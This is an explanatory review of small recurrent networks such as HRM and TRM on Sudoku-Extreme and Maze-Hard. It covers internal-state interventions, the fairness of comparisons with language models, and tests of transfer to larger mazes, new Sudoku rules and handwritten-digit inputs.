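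The early-stopping experiments still show that HRM solves some difficult puzzles in very few segments. Ge and colleagues compare this to image generators that turn random noise into a finished picture in two to four steps, and they question whether HRM is truly recurrent or works like a very deep network. Two to four segments of HRM amount to 48 to 96 layers. A parallel solver can fill all the currently forced cells in one round of propagation, so if a round takes two or three layers, 48 layers are enough for 16 to 24 rounds. Solving a puzzle in two segments therefore doesn't imply that HRM skipped the deductions.

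### Intervening in HRM's states

Rodrigues and Kang tested the released HRM by altering its internal states during a run. In Sudoku, the high-level state holds the developing solution. Replacing it with zeros in only the first segment lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, and doing so in only the last segment lowered it by 26.0 points. Freezing the high-level state after the first segment lowered the share by 9.1 points, while freezing it after about half the run had little effect. Freezing the low-level state made almost no difference.

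Replacing HRM's high-level state with one from a different Sudoku shifted its output toward the other puzzle's clues and even made it overwrite some of the clues it had been given. In mazes, the low-level state had this role. From the fifth segment onward, replacing it with one from another maze destroyed 43–56% of the valid paths, while replacing the high-level state had little effect until the end.

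These results count against the idea that each segment makes a fresh guess. HRM carries information about a specific puzzle from one segment to the next, and its later output depends on that information. But the results don't show whether the state improves gradually or in sudden leaps. The effects are averages over many puzzles, and a state that improved in one leap would also be more useful late in the run than early.

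Rodrigues and Kang then found that a simple formula applied to the high-level state could predict with about 88% accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. However, erasing the direction in the state that the formula relied on harmed HRM's answers no more than erasing a random direction. The state contains information about broken rules, but they found no sign that HRM uses it in this form.

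Rodrigues and Kang got a similar result with a finer method. They used a second network to split the states into thousands of features, then switched off the 50 most active. The share of correct cells fell by 3.63 percentage points, compared with 3.40 when they switched off 50 random features. In an HRM trained by looking back through all the steps of a segment, the drops were much larger but again almost equal, at 29.64 and 29.63 points. They conclude that HRM refines a solution state while taking the constraints into account, and that the work is spread widely across that state. Their experiments support the first claim only on average and don't identify an algorithm.

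### Trial and error in ordinary solvers

Ren and Liu say that HRM does not reason in the common-sense way, by gradually approaching the solution. By that standard, most Sudoku programs don't reason either, because they guess when their deductive rules run out, as *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes. People also resort to trial and error on hard puzzles.

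A graph of such a program's error would look much like Ren and Liu's graphs of HRM. Propagation quickly fills some cells, and then progress stalls while the program fills cells after each wrong guess and empties them again. The last correct guess sets off a chain of deductions that completes the grid. Flat error followed by a sudden drop is compatible with systematic search, so it can't show that HRM merely guesses.

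When a backtracking program finds a contradiction, it rules out every grid that contains the wrong guess, which is why Norvig's program needed so few guesses. *G-RRM* (2026) explains that backtracking will also eventually find a solution if one exists, because it explores every possibility it has not excluded. HRM has no such guarantee and can get stuck on a grid with two 5s in the same row.

### Tests that could separate the accounts

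Most of the evidence so far measures error over the whole grid after each segment, which is too coarse to answer the question. A closer test would check the grid after every update, record when each cell becomes correct, and compare this with the round in which propagation would fill it. If HRM works through deductions, cells that propagation fills early should become correct early. If it jumps between complete grids, many cells should become correct together, whatever their round. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* made a rougher comparison for whole puzzles and found a close match with chain depth in one network but a weak match in a smaller, more accurate one, so the answer may differ between networks.

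Rodrigues and Kang replaced entire internal states, but researchers could also change a single cell in the state halfway through a run. If the network deduces step by step, the change should spread first to the cell's 20 peers and then to their peers. To look for backtracking, researchers could check which digits change after two cells conflict. A network that backtracks would undo the digits that followed from the wrong guess, keep those that the clues force, and not return to a grid it had already rejected.

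The simplest test needs no new data. Sudoku-Extreme contains many easy puzzles that propagation alone can solve, and forum puzzles that require guessing. If HRM resembles a search program, its error should fall steadily on the easy puzzles and stall only on the forum puzzles. If its error on the easy puzzles also stays flat and then drops suddenly, Ren and Liu's account fits better.

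## Are the comparisons with language models fair?

The best-known comparison on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard comes from Wang and colleagues, who in 2025 tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with an "8K" budget, and DeepSeek-R1. All three language models scored 0% on both sets, while HRM, a small network, scored 55.0% on Sudoku-Extreme and 74.5% on Maze-Hard. The zeros are probably accurate for those models. But HRM had trained on the task and the language models had not, and newer language models solve about half of the Sudokus.

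### How the 2025 test worked

HRM trained only on the kind of puzzle it was tested on, either 1,000 Sudokus and transformed copies of them or 1,000 mazes. The language models had trained on a broad mix of text. Wang and colleagues gave them no extra training and sent them the puzzles through their APIs, the interfaces that let programs query the models.

Wang and colleagues say nothing more about the procedure. Davis and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in October 2026 and describe their procedure in much more detail.

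| Detail | Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Davis and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Not given | Printed in full |
| Token limit | Only the "8K" in Claude 3.7's label | 100,000 output tokens and one hour per puzzle |
| Tools, such as running code | Not mentioned | None described |
| Number of puzzles | Not given | 50 from each set |
| Treatment of unfinished answers | Not given | Counted as unsolved |

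The number of puzzles matters because a model can easily score zero on a small sample. A model that solves 5% of puzzles has a 60% chance of failing ten in a row, but only about one chance in 28,000 of failing 200 in a row.

The token limit matters because these models write out their reasoning before answering. A token is a short piece of text, and "8K" presumably means about 8,000 tokens of reasoning. In the October 2026 test, the three models wrote between 18,797 and 50,794 tokens per Sudoku on average, so Claude 3.7 may have had to answer long before it could finish reasoning.

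A prompt can also rule out the method a puzzle needs. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (2025) prompted models to use human techniques such as X-Wing and not to use or even simulate backtracking. With this prompt, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of ten puzzles. A hard Sudoku may be impractical to solve without trial and error, so the instructions could account for part of that failure.

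Still, other tests from the period suggest that better conditions would not have changed the result much. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku et al., 2025) tested the same three models on 70 puzzles with 9×9 grids, most with extra rules. When the models had to give the whole solution in one response, o3-mini-high solved two and the others solved none. The models solved between a third and three-quarters of the 4×4 puzzles, so they could follow Sudoku rules on a small scale.

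The amount of guessing in Sudoku-Extreme also can't explain the language models' scores of zero. About a quarter of its puzzles come from easy collections, so if Wang and colleagues drew a reasonably large random sample, the models failed even on puzzles that need almost no search.

### Old scores in new papers

Several later comparisons reuse the three zeros without running the models again. Jolicoeur-Martineau printed them beside TRM's scores in October 2025 and said where they came from. The company Pathway (2026) used them on its website in March to promote BDH, its own kind of language model. Its table lists BDH at 97.4% and "Leading LLMs" at 0%.

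By then, newer versions had replaced all three models. The two rows of Pathway's table also come from different tests. BDH's score is Pathway's own figure, based on about 250,000 puzzles, whereas the full Sudoku-Extreme test set has 422,786. Pathway doesn't say how many Sudokus BDH trained on, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model's design and how much from its training.

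*Generative Recursive Reasoning* also reprints the zero scores. Its table lists Claude 3.7 with a 16K budget, though Wang and colleagues tested it with 8K on these puzzles. The 16K label seems to come from merging two results, because Jolicoeur-Martineau lists the 8K version for Sudoku and the 16K version for ARC-AGI. The table also includes the newer GPT-5.2, Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but leaves their Sudoku scores blank.

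The paper presents the language models' scores as reference points for difficulty, "not as controlled baselines", which is fair. But it also concludes from them that Sudoku-Extreme remains hard for larger models, even though the table gives no score for its three newest models, which could have tested this. In contrast, Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, warn beside the table that they copied the zeros and did not retest the models.

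### Language models in 2026

Davis and colleagues tested language models on Sudoku-Extreme twice in 2026. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 solved none of 200 Sudokus and none of 200 mazes. In October, they tested three newer models on 50 puzzles from each set.

| Model, October 2026 | Sudoku-Extreme | Tokens per Sudoku | Cost per Sudoku | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 28,336 | $1.42 | 26% |
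| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 50,794 | $1.02 | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 18,797 | $0.19 | 12% |

The October scores are the latest on Sudoku-Extreme, and they disprove the claim that language models can't solve these puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than HRM's 55.0%, but with 50 puzzles its margin of error is about 13 points, so the lead could be due to chance. TRM and LDT, Davis and colleagues' own network, are still well ahead.

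The improvement between April and October may be smaller than it looks. The April models also scored zero on "snowflake" Sudoku, an easier variant. The October models solved it almost perfectly, but Davis and colleagues had changed the puzzles between the two tests. They give the token limit and reasoning settings only for October, so a stricter setup may explain some of the April zeros.

Evidence from other tests in early 2026 is mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on Sudoku, and they failed at every level of difficulty except for isolated successes by Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro at the easiest. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on logic puzzles. Models released before late 2024 solved almost nothing, and o3 solved 3.0%. Scores rose quickly from about November 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 60 of 300 puzzles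 (20%). Wang and colleagues therefore ran their test shortly before language models began to improve at this kind of puzzle.

Many of the October failures on Sudoku were unfinished attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the token limit on 14 of the 50 puzzles, and provider errors ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. Among the puzzles they finished, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75%, GPT-6 Astra 77% and GPT-6.1 Sol 56%. These rates probably overstate the models' ability, because the unfinished puzzles are likely to be the harder ones. Most of the wrong answers broke a rule of Sudoku, which a short program could have detected.

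The maze scores depend heavily on output format. Each language model had to write the maze back as 30 lines of 30 characters, and between 16 and 18 of each model's 50 answers were malformed, almost always because a row had only 29 characters. HRM can't make this mistake, because its output has one symbol for each of the 900 cells. Among correctly formatted answers, the two best language models solved about 40% of the mazes.

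Format doesn't explain the whole gap, because between 14 and 21 of each model's answers connected start and goal by a route that was too long. Davis and colleagues accepted any shortest path, and under the same rule their retrained HRM solved 84.6% of the full maze test set and TRM 91.9%. They used test scores to choose the best point in each network's training, which raises these two figures somewhat, but hardly enough to account for the gap.

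Researchers test language models on so few puzzles because of the cost. Running GPT-6 Astra on all 422,786 Sudokus would cost about $600,000, at $1.42 each. By comparison, training LDT takes 13 minutes on one B200 graphics processor.

### Specialists and general models

Wang and colleagues' comparison does support the conclusion that general training had not given language models this skill by 2025. That is informative because the models' training text almost certainly included the rules of Sudoku, solved examples and advice on technique. It is reasonable to test whether a system sold as a general reasoner can use that knowledge to fill in 50 or more digits without a mistake.

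Karasawa and Ichikawa provide the best evidence for this side, because they gave HRM and the language models the same 100 puzzles. These were ordinary 9×9 Sudokus that the Japanese publisher Nikoli made by hand for Sudoku-Bench. The released HRM, trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, solved 98%. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked without code or other tools, solved 0% to 4%.

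The language models were limited to 8,192 output tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out on most puzzles when it had to give the whole solution at once. Lifting the limit raised its score only from 0% to 2%. A second test let each model place one digit per turn until its first mistake. In puzzles with about 56 blank cells, Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed an average of 4.87 correct digits before failing. Token limits therefore don't explain most of the failures in 2025.

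The same puzzles were easy for HRM, which needed an average of 3.3 segments on those it solved, compared with 5.6 on a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. This fits the puzzles' low backtrack ratings and makes HRM's 98% less remarkable than the contrast with 0% suggests.

But the comparison doesn't rank HRM and the language models as reasoners, because the choice of task determines which system can attempt it. For Sudoku-Bench, Seely and colleagues chose 100 puzzles, of which 80 are variants with rules written in English. Digits along a line may have to increase, for example, or those on an arrow may have to add up to the digit in a circle. HRM can't attempt these variants as posed, because its input has symbols for digits and blanks but no way to state such a rule.

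Language models did poorly on Sudoku-Bench too, although they could attempt its puzzles. In May 2025 the best score was 14%, by o3-mini-high, and 11 of the 14 puzzles it solved were 4×4 grids.

Seely and colleagues describe one variant, *Ascension*, that starts with an empty grid. An expert took about four and a half minutes to find the deduction needed to get started, which combines the arrows with a rule about knight's moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but soon turned to guessing and failed. A human solver finds a new line of argument for such a puzzle, whereas a network trained on ordinary Sudoku applies the same procedure to every grid. The language models could do neither in 2025, but only Sudoku-Bench tests the ability to find new arguments.

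Pathway draws a stronger conclusion than either test supports. It argues that models which write their reasoning as text can't hold several possibilities at once, and that their failure on Sudoku shows a limit of the design. But the October 2026 models still write out their reasoning one token at a time, and they solved 44–68% of the sample, though the token counts suggest this may be an inefficient way to solve a Sudoku.

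### When the model may run code

A language model that can run programs can write a Sudoku solver like Norvig's and run it instead of solving the puzzle itself. There seems to be no published Sudoku-Extreme score for a language model with code execution. Such a score would mainly measure whether the model recognizes the puzzle, writes or remembers a correct program and copies the grid into it without errors.

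Pathway calls solving a puzzle with code "escaping" the game instead of understanding it. Banning code is sensible in a test of what a network can compute internally, which is why Karasawa and Ichikawa ban it. But researchers don't apply the ban evenly. LDT's score of 99.999% relies on an ordinary program that guesses and restarts for up to 10,000 rounds, while the language models in the same paper get one response per puzzle and no such program. If LDT's search loop counts as part of the system, it is hard to see why a solver written by a language model should not.

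*MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) shows how much limited help can change a score. GPT-5.5 received pictures of Sudokus and proposed full grids. It solved 45 of 200 puzzles when it was told only whether its grid was valid, and 73 when its corrections were guided by a MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for the assignment breaking the fewest rules. The higher score therefore measures the model and the solver together.

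Code would help more on some puzzles than on others. Every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme has the same rules, so one program solves them all. For Sudoku-Bench, a model would have to turn each puzzle's English rules into constraints that a program can check, which requires understanding them. Sudoku-Bench would therefore be a more informative test than Sudoku-Extreme if models could use code. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* reports results for models working as agents as well as for single answers, but on different puzzles, so its figures can't show how much the extra freedom helps.

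### Training language models on the puzzles

Researchers can make the comparison fairer by training a network built like a language model on the puzzles too. Such networks did well before HRM appeared, provided their training data included the steps of a solution and not just the answer.

In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (Shah et al., 2024), for example, a network writes out Sudokus piece by piece. Its training data listed the cells in the order a solver had filled them. The network solved about 94% of its test puzzles, which were much easier than most of Sudoku-Extreme. When trained without the solver's order, it failed to learn the task.

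The order matters because a network that writes one cell at a time can't go back. If it has to fill the top row first, it must often commit to a digit that depends on deductions elsewhere in the grid. In the solver's order, the digits already written determine the next cell's digit, so each step needs only a short deduction.

Lehnert and colleagues did something similar for mazes by training on the steps of A* search, which raised their largest network's score on 30×30 mazes from 19.3% to 70.2%. Wang and colleagues mention only the result below 20% when they cite this work to show that Transformers fail at mazes. This is partly justified, because HRM also trains without worked steps. But the higher score is the relevant one for their broader claim that step-by-step language models fail at such tasks, even though these mazes had much shorter paths than those in Maze-Hard.

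Training a language model on answers alone works badly. Davis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with about 1,000 times as many parameters as LDT, on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme. The model had to write the 81 digits of the solution without reasoning first. They also trained separate copies on easier puzzles, made by blanking random cells in the same solutions.

| Blank cells | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Original puzzles, about 56 |
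|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 98.6% | 84.1% | 78.6% | 55.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% |

On the original puzzles, all 32 attempts at each of 256 test puzzles were incorrect. LDT solved 96.5% after training on 1,000 puzzles without transformed copies, although it still applied random transformations while solving. Without those random transformations, it solved 31.6%.

This experiment removes one objection to the 2025 comparison, since the language model had now been trained on the same kind of puzzle. But it introduces another, because the model could not write out its reasoning, which language models depend on. In effect, the experiment uses a larger network to repeat Wang and colleagues' direct-prediction baseline, which also scored 0%.

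*Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) uses a million Sudoku-Extreme puzzles for training, a thousand times as many as HRM, but again without worked steps. It also tests on 1,000 puzzles from the same list instead of the standard test set, so its scores are not directly comparable with HRM's. A closer comparison would train a language model on HRM's 1,000 puzzles and their transformed copies, with a solver's steps written out, and test it on the standard set.

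## Does the skill carry over to new rules, sizes and inputs?

A person who can solve ordinary Sudokus can usually attempt one with a larger grid, an extra rule or handwritten digits. Researchers have tried all three changes on neural networks, though mostly on networks other than HRM and TRM. Only some of these experiments test whether a learned skill carries over, by giving the changed task to an already trained network without further training. In the others, researchers trained a new network for the changed task.

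### Larger mazes

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 cells and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13 cells, counting wall cells. None of the mazes had loops. A recurrent network trained to repeat its four layers 20 times solved about half of the larger mazes. Five extra repetitions at test time raised this to more than 70%.

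These networks use convolutional layers, which update each cell using only the cells around it. The same layer therefore works on a grid of any size, but each application moves information by only one cell, so a longer path needs more repetitions.

Running such a network for much longer can ruin its answers, which Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call "overthinking" in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. They made two changes to prevent it. The network receives the original maze again at every repetition, as HRM and TRM do with their puzzles. It also has to continue from its own half-finished states during training, which discourages it from learning steps that work only at a particular repetition.

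After training on 9×9 mazes, the new network solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Without the change to training, it solved 83%, and the networks that received the maze only once all failed. When the researchers replaced the network's internal state with one from a different maze, it went back to solving the maze in its input.

The table compares results for networks tested without further training. All the mazes are loop-free.

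| Network | Training size | Test size | Increase in area | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | 9×9 | 13×13 | 2 times | Over 70% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 9×9 | 59×59 | 43 times | 97% |
| Bansal and colleagues | 9×9 | 201×201 | 499 times | 74% |
| de Felice | 30×30 | 90×90 | 9 times | 81% |
| de Felice | 30×30 | 120×120 | 16 times | 47% |

de Felice's network has 32,000 parameters and trained on mazes from the Maze-Unique generator. It ran for 2,048 segments on each larger maze. If its errors were independent and equally rare in every cell, a score of 81% at 90×90 would imply about 69% at 120×120. The actual 47% is much lower, perhaps because the largest mazes needed still more segments. The network's learned stopping rule carried over badly, and answers from runs that it ended early were much worse than those from full runs.

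Success at one larger size doesn't guarantee success at an even larger one. Bansal and colleagues also tried a training method that penalized long runs. The resulting network solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes and no 59×59 mazes.

The choice of score also matters. *Metriplector* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.95 to 0.99 on 39×39 mazes for a small network trained on 15×15 ones. F1 combines the share of marked cells that belong to the path with the share of path cells that the network marked. A network with an F1 of 0.97 could miss about six cells of a 200-cell path in every maze, and so score zero by exact match.

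*The Lagrangian Brain* reports finding the shortest path in all 300 of its loop-free mazes, which measure up to 240×240. But the designers supplied its wave search, which works at any size, so little of this success comes from learned skill.

### Loops and starting points

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, showed that mazes can change in ways other than size. They tested two trained networks, PI-Net and Bansal and colleagues' DT-Net. Both had trained on 9×9 mazes in which the start was always a dead end.

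DT-Net trained on 9×9 mazes and, with enough repetitions, solved every test maze up to 99×99. In the training mazes, the start always had only one open neighbour. When the researchers allowed more than one, a change a person would hardly notice, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell from 100% to 94%.

Removing some walls to create loops reduced accuracy more. Accuracy fell rapidly as the number of loops grew, and running DT-Net for more than 30 repetitions didn't help.

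The failures suggest that DT-Net had learned something close to dead-end filling, which works unchanged on larger mazes but fails when there are loops. On 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, the two methods gave identical output 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. They differ when the start has several neighbours, which dead-end filling handles and DT-Net often doesn't. A network can therefore solve mazes 121 times larger than those in its training set and still be unable to find the shorter of two routes.

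Knutson and colleagues tried to fix this by training new networks on mazes with loops. Opening 1% of the remaining walls in the training mazes greatly improved accuracy over the whole range of test mazes. But as the training mazes gained more loops, the networks did worse on larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

In their experiments, DT-Net solved every maze, even though it ended up alternating between two internal states on most of them. PI-Net always settled at a fixed point but still failed on some large mazes. EqR's rule of keeping the attempt that has settled most firmly would therefore not work for a network like DT-Net.

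Language models that read images also struggle when mazes grow. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) trained two of them, Gemma3 and Qwen2.5-VL, on mazes and tested them on 200 6×6 mazes outside the training range. Both became much less accurate. Letting the models draw intermediate sketches helped Gemma3 but not Qwen2.5-VL.

### Larger Sudokus

A larger Sudoku has new symbols as well as more cells. HRM and TRM learn a list of numbers for each symbol, so a network trained on the digits 1 to 9 has no list for 10. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that neither network can therefore run on a 16×16 grid without further training.

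The paper's own network treats all digits alike, so it can accept puzzles with more than nine. After training only on 9×9 puzzles, it solved none of the larger Sudokus, but its partial score was 51.95% on 16×16 grids and 31.49% on 25×25 grids. Random choices would score much lower, so the network learned something that applies to larger grids.

### A Sudoku with two more rules

In X-Sudoku, each of the two long diagonals must also contain every digit once. *The Lagrangian Brain* tested its multiplier network, which solves nearly all of Sudoku-Extreme, on 200 X-Sudoku puzzles. The network had already learned the standard rules by counting which pairs never occur. The researchers then gave it 1,000 random grids that obeyed only the diagonal rule, and it learned that rule the same way. Using both sets of rules, it solved all 200 puzzles, although it had never seen an X-Sudoku before.

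The diagonal rule adds few constraints to standard Sudoku. Each diagonal has 36 pairs of cells, but 9 of those already share a box, so the two diagonals add 54 new pairs. Across the nine digits, that makes 486 prohibitions on top of the standard 7,290. The diagonals also add 18 groups that must each contain exactly one chosen candidate. The search stays the same, and the median puzzle took about 56,000 cell updates, not many more than an ordinary Sudoku.

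With the standard rules alone, the network solved none of the 200 puzzles and stopped on a wrong grid every time. An X-Sudoku usually has too few clues to determine a single solution without the diagonal rule. Even a perfect Sudoku program would therefore do badly under the standard rules, so the result is not a sign of weak reasoning.

The test shows that rules learned separately can work together, provided they have a form the network can detect. The researchers also had to make grids that followed only the new rule, which a human solver could learn from one sentence.

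Rules about sums would be much harder to learn this way. Suppose the digit in a circle must equal the sum of two other digits. The combination 3, 4 and 9 is forbidden, although any two of those digits can appear in their places if the third is different. A learner that counts only pairs would miss the rule. A 9×9 grid has about 262,000 possible pairs of filled cells but about 62 million possible triples. If digits were independent, roughly a quarter of the allowed triples would be missing from 1,000 grids by chance. Seeing nearly all of them would take about 13,000 grids.

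Nobody can add a diagonal rule to HRM or TRM in this way, because their knowledge of Sudoku is spread through millions of parameters. The models would need training on X-Sudokus.

### Controlled tests outside the training range

In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM, TRM and a related network, URM, and built their own recurrent network. They used the standard Sudoku and maze test sets, which contain the same kind of puzzle as the training sets. They added two tasks with controllable difficulty to test networks outside the training range.

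One is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The network receives a starting pattern and a number k, and must produce the pattern after k steps. The researchers generated 200,000 patterns on grids up to 17×17. They held some out of training entirely, and also tested the others at 1, 2, 3 and 10 steps beyond the training range.

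The other task is arithmetic with hidden operators. For example, the network might receive "3 5 ? 4 ?" and the result 32. Each operator follows the two numbers it combines, so the answer is plus and then times (3 + 5 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32). The longest problems have seven hidden operators and 4⁷ = 16,384 possible answers. Every test problem uses a combination of numbers that is absent from training. Some have results from 0 to 101, as in training, and others have results from 102 to 201.

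| Network | Arithmetic, results up to 101 | Arithmetic, results from 102 | Game of Life, training range | Game of Life, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without repeated layers | 78.5% | 7.5% | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| HRM | 92.0% | 13.8% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| TRM | 98.8% | 36.2% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| URM | 95.6% | 28.5% | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network | 96.3% | 71.2% | 66.1% | 65.8% |

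The four recurrent networks score within seven points of each other on arithmetic problems with familiar results, but their scores spread over nearly 60 points when the results are larger. HRM did well on new combinations of numbers but solved fewer than one in seven problems when the result was larger than any in training. The rules of arithmetic don't change when results reach 102, so its procedure must have depended on the range of results it had seen.

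Even for a single design, the score on problems with familiar results is a poor guide to the score on problems with larger ones. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained eight versions of their network that differed only in how far back through the repeated steps the training went. The version with the highest score on familiar results, 99.6%, solved just 17.9% of the problems with larger ones. They adopted the version that did best on larger results but left the training recipes of HRM, TRM and URM unchanged, so their 35-point lead over TRM is probably somewhat inflated.

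In the Game of Life tests, URM scored almost the same inside and outside the training range, which suggests it had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. But the tests may never have required a longer computation than the network had practised, because the researchers set the range separately for each pattern. A test might require step 12 of a pattern whose training examples ended at step 11, while other patterns in the training set ran much longer. The table's last column also averages all the tests outside the range, so it doesn't show how the networks did at 10 extra steps.

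### Sudoku from pictures

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one behind HRM, changed the form of the input. Their network, *SATNet*, contains a layer that learns logical rules and looks for an answer that breaks as few of them as possible. Trained on 9,000 easy Sudokus with about 36 clues each, it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. It scored the same when they scrambled the positions of all the inputs, in the same way for every puzzle, and trained it again. The score of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 15.1% to 0%, because it relied on related cells being close together.

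They then replaced each digit with a picture of a handwritten digit and put a small image-reading network in front of the logic layer. The combined network had to learn both to read digits and to solve Sudokus from the same 9,000 examples, and it solved 63.2% of the test puzzles. They put the best possible score at 74.7%. This is because a typical image-reading network recognizes 99.2% of such digits, so its chance of reading all of a puzzle's roughly 36 clues correctly is 0.992³⁶·² ≈ 0.75.

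Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, found that training had given the network the labels for the pictures, whose meaning it had seemed to work out from the puzzles alone. Training compared the network's whole output grid with the solution, including the cells that hold clues. The logic layer passes its clues through unchanged. When the clues are symbols, those cells are always right and the network learns nothing from them. When the clues are pictures, the output in a clue cell is the image reader's guess, so comparing it with the solution gives the image reader the correct digit for that picture.

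Chang and colleagues removed the clue cells from the comparison and trained the network ten times. Every run scored 0% on picture puzzles in both training and testing. The score on symbols stayed at 97.6%, which confirms that the leak affected only the pictures. Even with the leak, eight of ten runs failed completely, so the original 63.2% also depended on a lucky starting point.

Later work did solve the task without the leak. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) trained a Transformer that repeats one block of layers 32 times, without labels for the clues. It solved 93.5% of the same easy picture puzzles, while a repaired SATNet, which first sorts the pictures into groups by appearance, solved 64.8%. On harder puzzles with 17 to 34 clues, the Transformer solved 75.6% and the repaired SATNet solved none.

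A score of 93.5% is well above the supposed maximum of 74.7%. To reach it by reading each clue separately, a network would need to recognize about 99.8% of the digits. The Transformer may use Sudoku's rules to help read the digits, since a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 must be a 1 if its row already has a 7. The supposed maximum didn't account for this possibility.

The leak is hard to spot because it does not make the test score wrong. SATNet did solve 63.2% of new picture puzzles in the original run. The mistake was concluding that the network had learned to read on its own, when the training had taught it directly. A separate test set can't catch this kind of mistake, so researchers have to check what each part of a network can learn from the training signal, and then train again without the suspect part, as Chang and colleagues did.

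All the picture experiments also trained new networks on pictures. They show that a learning method can handle another form of input, but they don't test whether a network trained on symbols can transfer its skill to pictures.

### Tests still to run on Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard

The multiplier network is the clearest case of a Sudoku solver handling a new rule, using a search that people designed. For learned procedures, the best evidence of transfer comes from loop-free mazes, where networks trained on small grids solve much larger ones. Researchers have run few such tests on the systems that made Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard well known. HRM did well on Nikoli's handmade Sudokus after training on Sudoku-Extreme, but those puzzles have the same rules, size and symbols as the training puzzles. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* tests Sudoku and mazes outside the training range,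 but it trains separate networks for them.

Maze-Hard and Maze-Unique both use 30×30 grids with the same symbols, so testing a network trained on one with mazes from the other would take little effort. A network that had learned dead-end filling on Maze-Unique should fail on Maze-Hard, whose mazes have loops, while one that had learned to compare distances on Maze-Hard should have little trouble with Maze-Unique. There seem to be no published results for either direction, or for HRM or TRM on looped mazes larger than 30×30.

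An X-Sudoku uses the same 81 cells and ten symbols as a standard Sudoku. Researchers could train one TRM on X-Sudokus from scratch, fine-tune another that already solves Sudoku-Extreme on the same puzzles, and compare how many examples each needs. If the pretrained network needed far fewer, it would have learned something about Sudoku that still applies when the rules change.
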